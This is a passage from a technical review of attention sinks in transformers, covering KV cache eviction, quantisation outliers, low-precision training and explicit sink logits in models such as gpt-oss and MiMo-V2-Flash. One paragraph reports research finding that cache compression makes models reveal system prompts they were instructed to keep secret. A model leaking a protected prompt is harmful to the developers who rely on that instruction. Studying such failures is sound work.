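| Most attended to by recent queries (SnapKV) | 70.3% | 82.9% |
| Same, with a penalty for near-duplicates (R-KV) | 81.0% | 81.2% |

The low score for recent tokens could come from losing the sink or losing the question, since the model loses both together. SnapKV always keeps the sink tokens, yet keeping the rest of the prompt adds 12.6 points, so the content of the question matters too.

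When the prompt is protected from eviction, random selection does at least as well as the more elaborate rules in this test. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a reasoning model keeps restating the results it is using. Random selection fails on a fact that appears only once. When they stated a passcode once and asked for it much later, the model never recalled it with random selection but recalled it 84% of the time with R-KV.

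Prefix Sliding, a method from Muennighoff and colleagues, keeps the whole prompt and a window of recent tokens in the cache. It made existing models about three times faster at the same accuracy. The gain came from generating more reasoning tokens in the same time, not from improving their quality.

Trimming the prompt itself is riskier. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested StreamingLLM and four other methods on system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a user's text. Some instructions stopped working long before others. When an instruction to keep the system prompt secret came first, the models began to reveal the prompt while still following the instructions after it. StreamingLLM was among the methods most biased towards later instructions, because it keeps a few tokens from the start and otherwise favours those at the end.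 The output remains fluent when the sink is kept, so a user may not notice that the model has lost an instruction.

### Windows with sinks and linear attention

Linear attention avoids a growing cache by summarising all earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. Developers can convert a trained softmax model to linear attention with some extra training. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) point out that papers on such conversions usually compare the converted models with an unfairly weak baseline, a sliding window without a sink. They instead compared converted models with the original softmax models, which kept only the first four tokens and a short window of recent tokens and had no extra training.

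Their main result is that a 64-token window retains 99.0% of the original models' average score on six benchmarks, about the same as the best conversion method (99.1%). These benchmarks only require a model to rank given answers. When the models had to write out solutions to school mathematics problems, they scored between 0% and 2.7% with the same window. A 512-token window raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score to 41.7%, compared with 29.6% for the better of two converted versions and 75.6% for full attention.

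Some of the comparisons are also unreliable. QwQ-32B has identical scores with the window and with full attention on all six benchmarks, although the window lowers the MMLU score of every other model in that comparison by 2.8 to 6.2 points. This looks like a copying error, and it counts as one of the window's nine wins in eleven comparisons. In the tests of finding a hidden sentence, the scores for converted models come from another paper. The window's lead in these tests is large in relative terms, but at 4,096 tokens its best score on the hardest version is 23.0%, compared with 99.8% for full attention.

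These results do not fully support the title, because the comparison leaves out models trained with linear attention from the start. They do suggest that a window with sinks is a better first choice than a low-compute conversion to linear attention when memory is tight and the relevant text is recent. Developers who train a model with short windows from the start can instead build the sink into each head, as the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes, so that there is no sink token to evict.

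## Massive activations, low-precision arithmetic and stable training

Quantisation saves memory by storing each number in fewer bits. Most language models compute with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take up half the memory, and many chips multiply them faster. Massive activations make quantisation difficult because a few huge values widen the range that the 8-bit format has to cover.

### How one outlier spoils the rounding

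The simplest form of 8-bit quantisation turns a set of activations into whole numbers from −127 to 127. It divides each activation x by a step size s, rounds the result, and multiplies by s again when the model needs the value:

x̂ = s × round(x / s), where s = (largest magnitude in the set) / 127

This leaves 255 equally spaced values. The baseline model of Shangwen Sun and colleagues had a peak activation of 3,818, so its step size would be about 30. If the range reached only 20, the step size would be 0.157, as the table shows.

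| Original value | Stored with a range of ±3,818 | Stored with a range of ±20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 14 | 0 | 14.02 |
| 3,818 | 3,818 | 20 |

With the wide range, every value below 15 becomes zero, which erases nearly all the information about the text. The narrow range keeps that information but cuts off the massive activation, and Llama 2 stops working without its massive activations.

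One solution is to use several step sizes. Massive activations occur in only a few tokens, so giving each token its own step size limits the loss of precision to the sink's vector, whose small values hardly matter. Son, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization*, compared the options with 8-bit weights and activations. The first three columns below give the method and its perplexity, and the last gives the time to generate one token.

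| Step size for activations | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Time, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit model) | 5.47 | 6.13 | – |
| One, fixed in advance | 9,250.33 | 9,759.46 | 48.7 ms |
| One, computed during use | 8.01 | 23.86 | 50.6 ms |
| One per token, computed during use | 5.47 | 6.22 | 51.8 ms |

At 8 bits, outliers are therefore mostly a problem of speed and convenience. Separate step sizes restore almost all the accuracy but take about 6% longer in this test, and they add communication when a model runs on several chips. At 4 bits, separate step sizes are no longer enough. Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 130 even with a separate step size for each token and SmoothQuant, a common method that shifts part of the activations' size into the weights.

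### Why idle heads lead to outliers

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) traced the outliers to attention heads that add almost nothing to a token's representation. In BERT, over 97% of the outliers, defined as values more than six standard deviations from the mean, were at separators, full stops and commas. The head associated with the most affected channel put nearly all its attention on these tokens, and their value vectors were small. In a vision transformer, uninformative background patches had the same role.

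Their explanation has four steps:

1. An idle head puts nearly all its weight on tokens with small values.
2. Softmax gives the other tokens a weight of exactly zero only if their logits are infinitely far below the highest one. With two tokens, a gap of 5 leaves the second with 0.7% of the weight, and a gap of 10 leaves it with 0.005%.
3. Normalisation limits the size of the vectors from which a head computes its logits. The preceding feed-forward block therefore has to write a very large value to produce a wide gap.
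4. Because no weight ever reaches zero, the gradient never disappears completely, and longer training makes the outliers larger.

The third step does not always hold, because models can learn sinks without massive activations. The pressure described in the fourth step is real, but the Bigram-Backcopy experiments suggest that it weakens quickly as the sink grows.

### Clipped softmax

Bondarenko and colleagues proposed a version of softmax that can reach zero with ordinary logits:

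clipped softmax(x) = clip((ζ − γ) × softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1)

Here ζ is at least 1 and γ is at most 0. The formula stretches the weights to the range from γ to ζ, then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, any weight below 0.03/1.03, or about 0.029, becomes exactly zero.

Clipping removes the need for a sink in a text of 128 tokens, the length used for BERT. Attention spread evenly over the text gives each token a weight of 0.0078, which clipping turns into zero, so the head adds nothing. A clipped weight also has no gradient, which stops training from pushing the logits further apart.

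Lowering γ from −0.003 to −0.03 reduced BERT's peak activation from 688 to 20 and its 8-bit perplexity from 636 to 4.55. Raising ζ above 1 made little difference.

The next table shows the main results for clipped softmax and gated attention, which Bondarenko and colleagues tested as an alternative. OPT is a language model with a causal mask, and ViT classifies images. BERT's perplexity is measured on hidden words in the middle of a text, so it isn't comparable with OPT's.

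| Model | Attention | Peak activation | Before quantisation | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (perplexity) | Softmax | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| | Clipped | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| | Gated | 39.2 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125M (perplexity) | Softmax | 340 | 15.84 | 21.18 |
| | Clipped | 63.2 | 16.29 | 37.20 |
| | Gated | 8.7 | 15.55 | 16.02 |
| ViT (accuracy) | Softmax | 359 | 80.75% | 69.24% |
| | Clipped | 73.7 | 80.89% | 79.77% |
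| | Gated | 79.8 | 81.01% | 79.82% |

Clipped softmax works well in BERT and ViT but makes OPT worse. Bondarenko and colleagues have no explanation for this, but the causal mask may be the reason. They recommend tying γ to the maximum text length, which for OPT was 512 tokens. With γ = −4/512, clipping removes weights below about 0.008. The causal mask lets the tenth token of a text attend to only ten tokens. Attention spread evenly over them gives each a weight of 0.1, far above the cutoff, so a head at that position would still need a sink to be idle.

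Smaller outliers also don't guarantee good accuracy after quantisation. In OPT-1.3B, gated attention reduced the 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, but the gated model had a perplexity of 12.2 before quantisation.

### Protecting the sink in a finished model

Bondarenko and colleagues trained most of their models from scratch, but they also studied how gated attention can reduce outliers during fine-tuning of larger pre-trained models. Engineers can avoid retraining by leaving the sink out of quantisation. This is easy for the BOS token because the causal mask makes its keys and values the same for every text.

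*IntactKV* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) computes these keys and values once with the original model, saves them, and loads them into the quantised model's cache. The method can also do this for a fixed system prompt, whose saved keys and values take up 0.13% as much space as the model's parameters in a 7B Vicuna chat model. In the first Llama 7B, with weights rounded to 3 bits, using the saved keys and values for BOS lowered perplexity from 9.15 to 8.52, compared with 7.36 at full precision. With AWQ, a more careful way of quantising the weights, perplexity fell less, from 8.26 to 8.12.

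Liu and colleagues also prove that keeping the sink's keys and values exact cannot raise an upper bound on the error in a head's output. But the bound doesn't account for attention weights, so it doesn't explain why protecting the sink would help more than protecting other tokens. Their measurements are better evidence that it does. As they protected more tokens from the start of a text, the error fell most sharply when they reached a sink.

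Quantising the KV cache causes a different problem, because a sink's keys and values are unusually small. Suppose the keys of ordinary tokens in one channel lie between 8 and 12, while the sink's key is 0.5. A range that covers them all must span 11.5 instead of 4, which makes the rounding steps almost three times as large. Su and Yuan (2025), in *KVSink*, measured the effect in Llama 2 7B with 4-bit numbers and ranges fixed in advance. When they quantised each token separately, leaving the sinks out reduced the rounding error by 81% for keys and 68% for values.

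Many methods protect only the first few tokens, so they miss sinks that form later in the sequence. KVSink finds these sinks while the model processes the prompt. At the layer where massive activations first appear, it selects the tokens with the largest values in one channel known to carry those activations. This avoids computing a full attention map, which fast attention software doesn't provide.

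In Llama 2 70B, where delimiters and common words can also acquire massive activations, the choice of which tokens to protect made a large difference. With a 4-bit cache, perplexity was 59.5 when the first five tokens were protected, and within 2.5 of the full-precision model's when KVSink chose the five tokens.

Su and Yuan also added their method, KVSink, to KVQuant, which protects only the first token. With a 2-bit cache, perplexity fell from 16.26 to 5.10 in Llama 2 13B and from 9.75 to 8.83 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The full-precision models scored 4.57 and 6.75. These comparisons are less fair because KVSink protected five tokens rather than one. In Llama 2 13B, only the first token normally acquires massive activations, so later sinks probably don't explain the largest gain.

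Son and colleagues place a new sink in front of the text. Their method, CushionCache, builds a short prefix one token at a time, each time choosing the token that most reduces the quantisation error in the text that follows. It stops when another token would cut the error by less than half. It then adjusts the prefix's stored keys and values by gradient descent, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

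The prefix attracts the attention that would otherwise go to sinks in the text, and the later tokens no longer develop large outliers. In Llama 3 8B, the largest value entering the last layer fell from 288 to 4.9. With a single fixed step size, perplexity dropped from 9,759 to 7.41. With a separate step size for each token, outliers had done little harm, and perplexity fell only from 6.22 to 6.15. Finding the prefix took almost 16 hours on four GPUs, but using it added less than half a millisecond per token.

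### Training with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Low precision can speed up training too, but an error in one step affects every later step. Developers usually train with floating-point formats such as FP8, which represent data with outliers more accurately than 8-bit integers do because their possible values lie closer together near zero. If software scales a peak of 3,818 down to 448, the limit of the common E4M3 version of FP8, an ordinary value of 1 becomes 0.12, which FP8 can still store with an error of a few percent.

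To save time, software often chooses the scale from the largest values in recent training steps. If an activation suddenly grows well beyond those values, it overflows the low-precision format's range.

Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, trained GPT-2-style models with this simple kind of scaling, using one scale for each whole matrix. Training collapsed at every size from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They then added a penalty for large activations to the loss:

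total loss = prediction loss + λ × the average of (|A| / 3)⁴

where A is an activation leaving a layer and λ was 0.01. An activation of 1.5 adds 0.06 to the sum behind the average, and one of 3 adds 1. At 30, it adds 10,000. The penalty therefore hardly affects ordinary values but strongly discourages outliers.

| Model | 16-bit perplexity, no penalty | FP8, no penalty | FP8, with penalty | Peak with penalty |
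|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 20.04 | 169.81 | 19.26 | 17 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.6B | 13.84 | 93.28 | 12.58 | 19 |
| GPT-2 style, 7B | – | 67.12 | 12.02 | 20 |

Without the penalty, the peak activation in GPT-2 XL was 32,889. FP8 training with the penalty processed 36% more text per second than 16-bit training. Models trained with the penalty were also easier to quantise. With SmoothQuant, the ordinary GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 14.81 when the residual stream stayed at high precision, but 1,876.70 when it was 8-bit as well. The model trained with the penalty had a perplexity of 12.89 with the 8-bit residual stream.

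Liang and colleagues have no 16-bit run at seven billion parameters, so the table cannot show whether FP8 training reduces accuracy at that size. Outliers rule out the simplest and fastest method of FP8 training, but other methods are still possible. DeepSeek-V3 has massive activations, and its developers trained it largely in FP8 by giving small blocks of numbers their own scales and keeping sensitive parts at higher precision.

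Liang and colleagues argue that outliers come from the structure of the trained weights rather than the data. Part of their evidence is that random noise also produces outliers in a trained Qwen model. Their explanation is compatible with the no-op account, though they present it as an alternative. Random input still has a first position, and the weights that turn the first token into a sink do so for almost any token.

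The margin is much smaller in 4-bit training because FP4 has only eight magnitudes, from 0 to 6. Nvidia's NVFP4 format gives every block of 16 numbers its own scale, which confines an outlier's damage to its own block. In a block containing 3,818, every value below about 159 would still round to zero. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) identifies softmax and SwiGLU as sources of outliers. The largest attention logit grew from 4 to 10 during training as attention became more concentrated, and quadratic spikes from SwiGLU often exceeded FP4's range, causing overflow and divergence.

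### The case that outliers help training

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that outliers are useful because they let a model control the size of everything else, which they call outlier-driven rescaling. In softmax, raising the sink's logit lowers the weights of all other tokens, while the sink's short value vector adds little to the attention output.

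They found a similar pattern in RMSNorm. Certain channels of the residual stream have large values, which they call residual sinks, at nearly every token. Unlike massive activations, residual sinks aren't confined to particular tokens, so giving each token its own step size cannot isolate them. They remain in Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS, where gates or learned sink logits have removed the massive activations.

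A four-channel example shows how a residual sink can work. Suppose the first three channels have the value 1 and the fourth has the value *a*. The fourth channel also has a learned gain of 0.004, the lowest that Qiu and colleagues found in one model's residual-sink channel.

| a | RMS of the vector | First three outputs | Fourth output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 each | 0.004 |
| 10 | 5.07 | 0.20 each | 0.008 |

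Increasing a shrinks the other three outputs to a fifth of their size, while the tiny gain keeps the fourth small. More generally, if the outlier makes up a share r of the vector's length and its gain is negligible, the root mean square of the output is at most the largest gain times √(1 − r²).

Qiu and colleagues tested whether training depends on this by training models with two billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and suppressing the outliers in several ways. The peak learning rate was 0.0043 except where the table lists a different value.

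| Change | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clip the residual stream at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clip it at 100 or 10 | – | diverged |
| Replace SiLU with a sigmoid in the feed-forward blocks | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Use DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm, learning rate 0.001 | – | diverged |
| Same, learning rate 0.0005 | 73 | 2.216 |

The run clipped at 1,000 finished, but its loss often spiked. A model with gated attention did not diverge when clipped at 10, and clipping raised its loss only from 1.957 to 1.960. This suggests that the instability comes mainly from attention heads that have lost their usual way of controlling their output.

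These experiments show that suppressing outliers can destabilise training, but not that every stable model needs them. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained their larger DynamicTanh model and its baseline at the same learning rate, 0.0003, and the DynamicTanh model predicted text as well as the baseline. Qiu and colleagues used 0.0005 for DynamicTanh and 0.0043 for the baseline, so the difference in learning rate may explain some of the gap in final loss.

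The penalty in *TWEO* is another counterexample, since it kept activations near 20 without a gate. The method of suppression may matter, because clipping usually blocks the gradient from any value above the limit, so training gets no signal to reduce it, whereas a penalty pushes the model towards smaller values. The models also differ in design. Qiu and colleagues do not establish why rescaling would help training.

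### Stable training, accurate rounding and robust representations

Papers on sinks use "stability" for different properties, which can make compatible results look contradictory. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists unstable training among the harms of sink-related outliers, while Qiu and colleagues say outliers make training more stable. In FP8 with a coarse scale, outliers can overflow and end a training run. In 16-bit training they fit easily, and an ordinary softmax model may diverge if it cannot form them.

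A model that trains better can still lose more accuracy when quantised. Qiu and colleagues added a learned scaling vector before each RMSNorm in a model with 24.6 billion parameters, which moved the outliers from the residual stream into the normalisation. The peak activation fell from 1,960 to 988, and the average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 52.71 to 52.99. After 4-bit quantisation with SmoothQuant, however, the changed model scored 50.23 and the original 51.23. A model with a gate after each normalisation, which reduces the need for outliers, scored 54.79 before quantisation and 53.56 after it.

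Representations are robust if changing one token has little effect on the others, as tested by replacing one word in Gemma's input. Perplexity after quantisation doesn't measure this, because rounding changes every token slightly instead of changing one token a lot. Robustness need not conflict with accurate quantisation. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports a strong sink in a model whose residual vectors were much shorter than usual, so the huge values that make rounding inaccurate aren't necessary for a head to send its attention to a token that adds no new information.

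## Giving each head an explicit sink

An idle head has to put its attention somewhere, and designers can give it a built-in sink to use instead of a token. The model then no longer has to turn its first token into a default key. Several recent open-weight models have such a sink, usually one learned number per head.

### Five designs

For one query with logits z₁ to zₙ, let

S = exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)

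Ordinary softmax gives token j a weight of exp(zⱼ) / S. Each design in the table adds one term to this denominator. The last column shows how many learned numbers each design would add to the 60-million-parameter model of Gu and colleagues, which has 80 heads of 96 dimensions each.

| Design | Weight of token j | What the sink adds to the output | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-off-by-one | exp(zⱼ) / (1 + S) | nothing | 0 |
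| Sink logit s | exp(zⱼ) / (exp(s) + S) | nothing | 80 |
| Learned key k₀, zero value | exp(zⱼ) / (exp(q · k₀ / √d) + S) | nothing | 7,680 |
| Learned key k₀ and value v₀ | the same | the sink's weight × v₀ | 15,360 |
| Learned token before every text | the same, with k₀ computed from the token | the sink's weight × the token's value | 768 |

The learned token has few parameters but adds the most computation. It takes up a position in the text, every layer processes it, and its keys and values stay in the KV cache. In the other designs, the sink exists only inside the attention heads.

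Evan Miller proposed softmax-off-by-one in a 2023 essay, *Attention Is Off By One*. Xiao and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are all zeros. A zero key has a logit of 0 with every query, so the token adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator.

The logits in the earlier three-token example were 3, 1 and 0, which gives S = 23.80. With softmax-off-by-one, the weights are 0.810, 0.110 and 0.040, for a total of 0.960. Lowering all three logits by 10 left the ordinary softmax weights unchanged, but with softmax-off-by-one it reduces the total to 0.001. The head can therefore bring its output close to zero by giving every token a very low logit.

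Software usually subtracts the largest logit before computing exponentials, which prevents overflow and doesn't change the result of ordinary softmax. With an explicit sink, the size of the logits matters, so the software has to subtract the same number from the sink's logit too. If it left the 1 unchanged in the lowered example, the weights would add up to 0.54 instead of 0.001. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives a formula that includes the sink's logit when finding the maximum and then subtracts the maximum from it as well.

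### The sink as a gate

An explicit sink with no value vector has the same effect as multiplying the output of ordinary attention by a number between 0 and 1. With a sink logit s, the output is

o = (exp(z₁)v₁ + … + exp(zₙ)vₙ) / (S + exp(s))

Multiplying and dividing by S separates this into two factors:

o = [S / (S + exp(s))] × [(exp(z₁)v₁ + … + exp(zₙ)vₙ) / S]

The right-hand factor is the ordinary softmax output. Since ln S is the logsumexp of the logits, the left-hand factor is

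S / (S + exp(s)) = 1 / (1 + exp(s − ln S)) = sigmoid(logsumexp(z) − s)

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, use this identity to compare types of attention.

The logsumexp is never below the highest logit and never exceeds it by more than ln n. The gate therefore opens when the best matches are strong, but it also opens when there are many weak ones. Softmax-off-by-one, where s = 0, handles the second case badly. With 1,000 keys at logit 0, the gate is 1,000 / 1,001, or 0.999, so the head is fully active although nothing stands out. To bring the gate down to 0.01, the head needs

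logsumexp(z) = ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ −4.6

which means that every logit has to be near −4.6 − ln 1,000, or −11.5.

A head can reach such logits if all its keys share a direction and its queries point the opposite way, but this uses up part of the query and key vectors. A learned sink logit s makes this arrangement unnecessary. With s = 11.5, the gate is about 0.01 when all 1,000 logits are 0, and it rises to about 0.5 when one of them reaches 11.5.

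A sink logit is still a fixed number, so the gate opens further as the number of keys, n, grows, just as an ordinary sink with a fixed logit loses its share of attention. Sliding-window layers largely avoid this problem because they cap n. With a window of 128 tokens, ln n never exceeds 4.9, so a sink logit that works for a full window works for text of any length.

The same formula applies to ordinary sinks. Fu and colleagues show that if the first token's value is close to zero, the rest of the head's output is multiplied by

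sigmoid(logsumexp of the other logits − z₁)

where z₁ is the first token's logit. Since z₁ depends on the query, an ordinary sink is in one respect more flexible than the sink logit designed to replace it. A learned key with a zero value keeps this flexibility.

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) argues that sink logits limit how well a model can adapt its attention to context because they don't depend on the input. This is partly right. The gate does depend on the input through the token logits, but those logits also determine which tokens the head attends to. To reduce its output without changing how it divides attention among tokens, a head has to lower all their logits by the same amount. A separate input-dependent gate, covered in the next section, can reduce the output without changing the logits.

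The identity also lets Fu and colleagues run models with sink logits without special software. FlashAttention, a widely used program for fast attention, doesn't return the attention weights, but it can return the logsumexp. They run it unchanged and multiply its output by the gate.

### A zero sink and a learned token in small models

Xiao and colleagues trained three models with 160 million parameters to see whether a built-in sink would make it easier to trim the cache. One used ordinary softmax, one used softmax-off-by-one, and one had a learned token at the start of every training text. All three used the Pythia-160M training recipe with a smaller batch size and ran for 143,000 steps. The table shows perplexity on one long book with a cache of 1,024 tokens.

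| Initial tokens kept | Ordinary softmax | Softmax-off-by-one | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.87 | 29,214 | 1,235 |
| 1 | 18.49 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| 2 | 18.05 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| 4 | 18.05 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with the learned token needs only that token in addition to the recent ones. The ordinary model needs two, although keeping just one brings its perplexity to within half a point of its best.

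Xiao and colleagues write that softmax-off-by-one alleviates the sink problem to some extent, but these results suggest the opposite. Without its initial tokens, the model with softmax-off-by-one does far worse than the ordinary one, and it also does worse with one or two of them. It clearly still formed sinks on real tokens. The gate identity explains why it might, since a fixed 1 barely closes the gate when a thousand keys have ordinary logits. It doesn't explain why losing the initial tokens does a thousand times more damage than with ordinary softmax. The comparison covers only one training run per design and one book, so it is weak evidence about softmax-off-by-one in general.

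The learned token didn't noticeably change the model's performance on seven standard benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the score rose from 18.6% to 19.6%, but both are below the 25% or so that guessing would give. For a model this size, the benchmarks can show little more than that the token does no serious harm.

A learned token works much like a BOS token that is always first in training, and the model comes to depend on it in the same way.

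### Why the key matters more than the value

A learned token has both a key and a value, so Xiao and colleagues' experiment cannot show which of them the model needs. Gu and colleagues separated the two in their 60-million-parameter model. In the variant in the last row of the table, the head adds a learned value vector directly to its output at every position, without giving it any attention weight.

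| Addition to each head | Sink rate at the addition | Sink rate at token 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned token before the text | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, zero value | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

A learned key removes the sink from the first token even if it has no value vector, while a learned value alone leaves the sink almost unchanged. This counts against the idea that the first token becomes a sink mainly to supply a constant vector. If that were the main reason, letting a head add a constant directly should weaken the sink. The test is imperfect because a sink's contribution grows with the attention weight on it, whereas the learned value is the same at every position.

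The learned key must be an extra key, because adding the same learned vector to every existing key would change all of a query's logits by the same amount, and softmax would cancel the change.

The slot's value vector doesn't have to be zero, but the slot stops working as a sink if the vector is too large. When Gu and colleagues fixed the value to a vector of length 20 with a single non-zero entry, the sink went back to the first token, as described earlier. They repeated the test with a vector of the same length spread evenly over all its entries, and the sink rate fell to 0.00% at the slot and rose to 11.21% at the first token.

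Learned keys also removed the massive activations, with or without a learned value. With the learned token, they moved to that token, because the model still had to build a default key from an embedding. This is a good reason for designers who want to quantise a model to put the sink inside the heads.

When all heads shared one learned key and value, the sink tended to return to the first token. This happened less when they shared only the key and the value was zero. A zero value is probably harmless in every head, while a shared learned value may suit some heads but interfere with others.

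With a learned key, about 59 of the 80 heads had a sink, compared with about 15 in the ordinary model. The loss improved by only 0.01. Many more heads evidently use a sink when it is easy to form, but this hardly helps a model of this size predict text.

Two related designs had other aims. In 2019, Sukhbaatar and colleagues added persistent memory vectors, a large set of learned keys and values, to each attention layer. These vectors were meant to store general knowledge and replace the feed-forward blocks, so unlike a sink they needed informative values. Vision transformers had been storing global information in background patches of the image, and in 2023 Darcet and colleagues gave them a few extra learned tokens, called registers. The unusually large vectors in those patches disappeared, and the attention maps became cleaner. The model discards the registers at the end, but unlike a sink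 logit, they can hold information about the image during processing.

### Sink logits compared with ordinary softmax

Fu and colleagues trained models of three sizes with ordinary softmax and with sink logits, using 20 training tokens per parameter. They measured prediction in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text, where lower is better. The score is the average over ten benchmarks.

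| Parameters | Bits per byte, ordinary | Bits per byte, sink logits | Score, ordinary | Score, sink logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.8152 | 0.8123 | 39.54 | 40.31 |
| 1 billion | 0.7591 | 0.7583 | 42.59 | 43.27 |
| 2 billion | 0.7243 | 0.7226 | 45.46 | 46.35 |

Sink logits improved bits per byte at every size, but only by 0.1% to 0.4%. At one billion parameters, the model with sink logits also had the higher benchmark average, but the ordinary model would have been ahead without BoolQ. On that set of yes-or-no questions, the ordinary model scored 47.06%, worse than guessing. The result at two billion parameters is more convincing because the model with sink logits did better on nine of the ten benchmarks.

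Their explanation is that an ordinary sink restricts queries and keys. Most queries have to lie close to the first token's key, and other keys have to stay away from it, which leaves less room to distinguish between relevant tokens. Plots of queries and keys in released models show this separation in models with ordinary sinks but not in those with sink logits. But the plots reduce vectors with dozens of dimensions to two, and the models differ in much more than their sinks.

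The gate also measures how active a head is. Its average over many tokens was high for some heads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and very low for many others. Fu and colleagues call this head collapse and regard it as wasted capacity. They added a penalty for uneven use of the heads to the training loss, which raised the scores of the models with sink logits by 0.80, 0.48 and 0.15 points, from the smallest to the largest. These small gains suggest that some of the inactivity is wasteful, because spreading the work more evenly should have lowered the scores if every inactive head were specialized for particular inputs. However, the gains shrank as these models got larger.

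### Open-weight models with sink logits

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head has a learned bias in the softmax denominator, which lets the head attend to no tokens. With 64 heads per layer, this adds 2,304 parameters across the 36 layers of the larger model and 1,536 across the 24 layers of the smaller one.

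The layers of gpt-oss alternate between attention to the whole text and a sliding window of 128 tokens. *Heads of Security* (2026), which describes how to add security gates to gpt-oss, notes that the first token soon falls outside the window in a windowed layer, but the sink logit always remains available. The paper also warns that adding the same bias to every token's logit, which would have no effect in an ordinary model, changes the total weight the tokens receive in gpt-oss unless the sink gets the same bias.

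Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, depends on short windows even more. Of its 48 layers, 39 have a window of 128 tokens and the other 9 attend to the whole text. According to its technical report, the model follows the gpt-oss design, with a sink logit for each attention head. The report doesn't distinguish between the two types of layer when describing these sinks.

Xiaomi tested the design on a model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens. The table shows benchmark scores before any training on longer texts.

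| Attention | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in every layer, no sink logits | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, no sink logits | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, sink logits | 58.3 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 |
| Mostly 512-token windows, sink logits | 58.3 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 37.9 | 10.0 |

In the models with 128-token windows, adding sink logits raises scores by 3.4 points on MMLU and 3.7 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but makes no difference on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The windowed model with sink logits also beats the model that attends to the whole text in every layer, but that model has no sink logits, so it is unclear from this comparison whether short windows are themselves an advantage.

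After training on longer texts, the model with 128-token windows matched or beat the one with full attention on four long-context tests. The model with 512-token windows did much worse on some of them. On MRCR, which tests finding the right passage in a long conversation, it scored 19.6, compared with 34.4 for the model with 128-token windows. Both windowed models had sink logits, so an explicit sink doesn't guarantee good use of distant text. Xiaomi suggests that when windows are very short, only the full-attention layers handle long-range connections, and they learn to do it better as a result.

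*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes sink logits in a model built for contexts of a million tokens. Its attention layers merge the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one compressed entry. One type of layer selects a limited number of these entries for each query, while the other compresses more heavily and attends to all of them. Both types also attend to a short window of recent tokens and have a learned sink logit for each head. Fu and colleagues report that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, so the sink logit doesn't completely replace it as a sink.

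The Chinese company MiniMax tested the gpt-oss design on a pilot model with about 10 billion parameters, of which 1.47 billion are active for each token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports that in some heads the sink logit took most of the attention that would have gone to the first token, while in others it received little and the first token remained the sink. Perplexity on text from AI agent tasks did not consistently improve, so MiniMax left the sink logits out of the final recipe to avoid the extra parameters and complexity.

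| Model | Where the sink logits are | Effect compared with no sink logits |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b and 20b | windowed and full-attention layers | no comparison in the architecture description |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | each attention head, in a model with mostly windowed layers | clear gains on most tests in a 32-billion-parameter model |
| DeepSeek-V4 | both types of compressed attention | no comparison in the architecture description |
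| MiniMax pilot model | tested, then dropped | no consistent gain |

The results from Xiaomi and MiniMax are compatible if sink logits help most when heads would otherwise have no sink. In Xiaomi's test, most layers could not attend to the first token. MiniMax's layers select which parts of the text to attend to, and they learned to select the beginning without being forced to, so their heads already had a sink.

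This doesn't explain why the first token keeps its role in some models with sink logits and loses it in others. GPT-OSS-20B has almost no first-token sinks, even though half its layers attend to the whole text. Where the first token keeps its role, it may do so because its logit can vary with the query, while a sink logit is fixed, and some heads may need that variation. The logits from Gu and colleagues' learned keys can also vary with the query, and those keys displaced the first token completely. Training the same model once with sink logits and once with learned keys would test this explanation.

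### Why a sink doesn't sharpen attention in long texts

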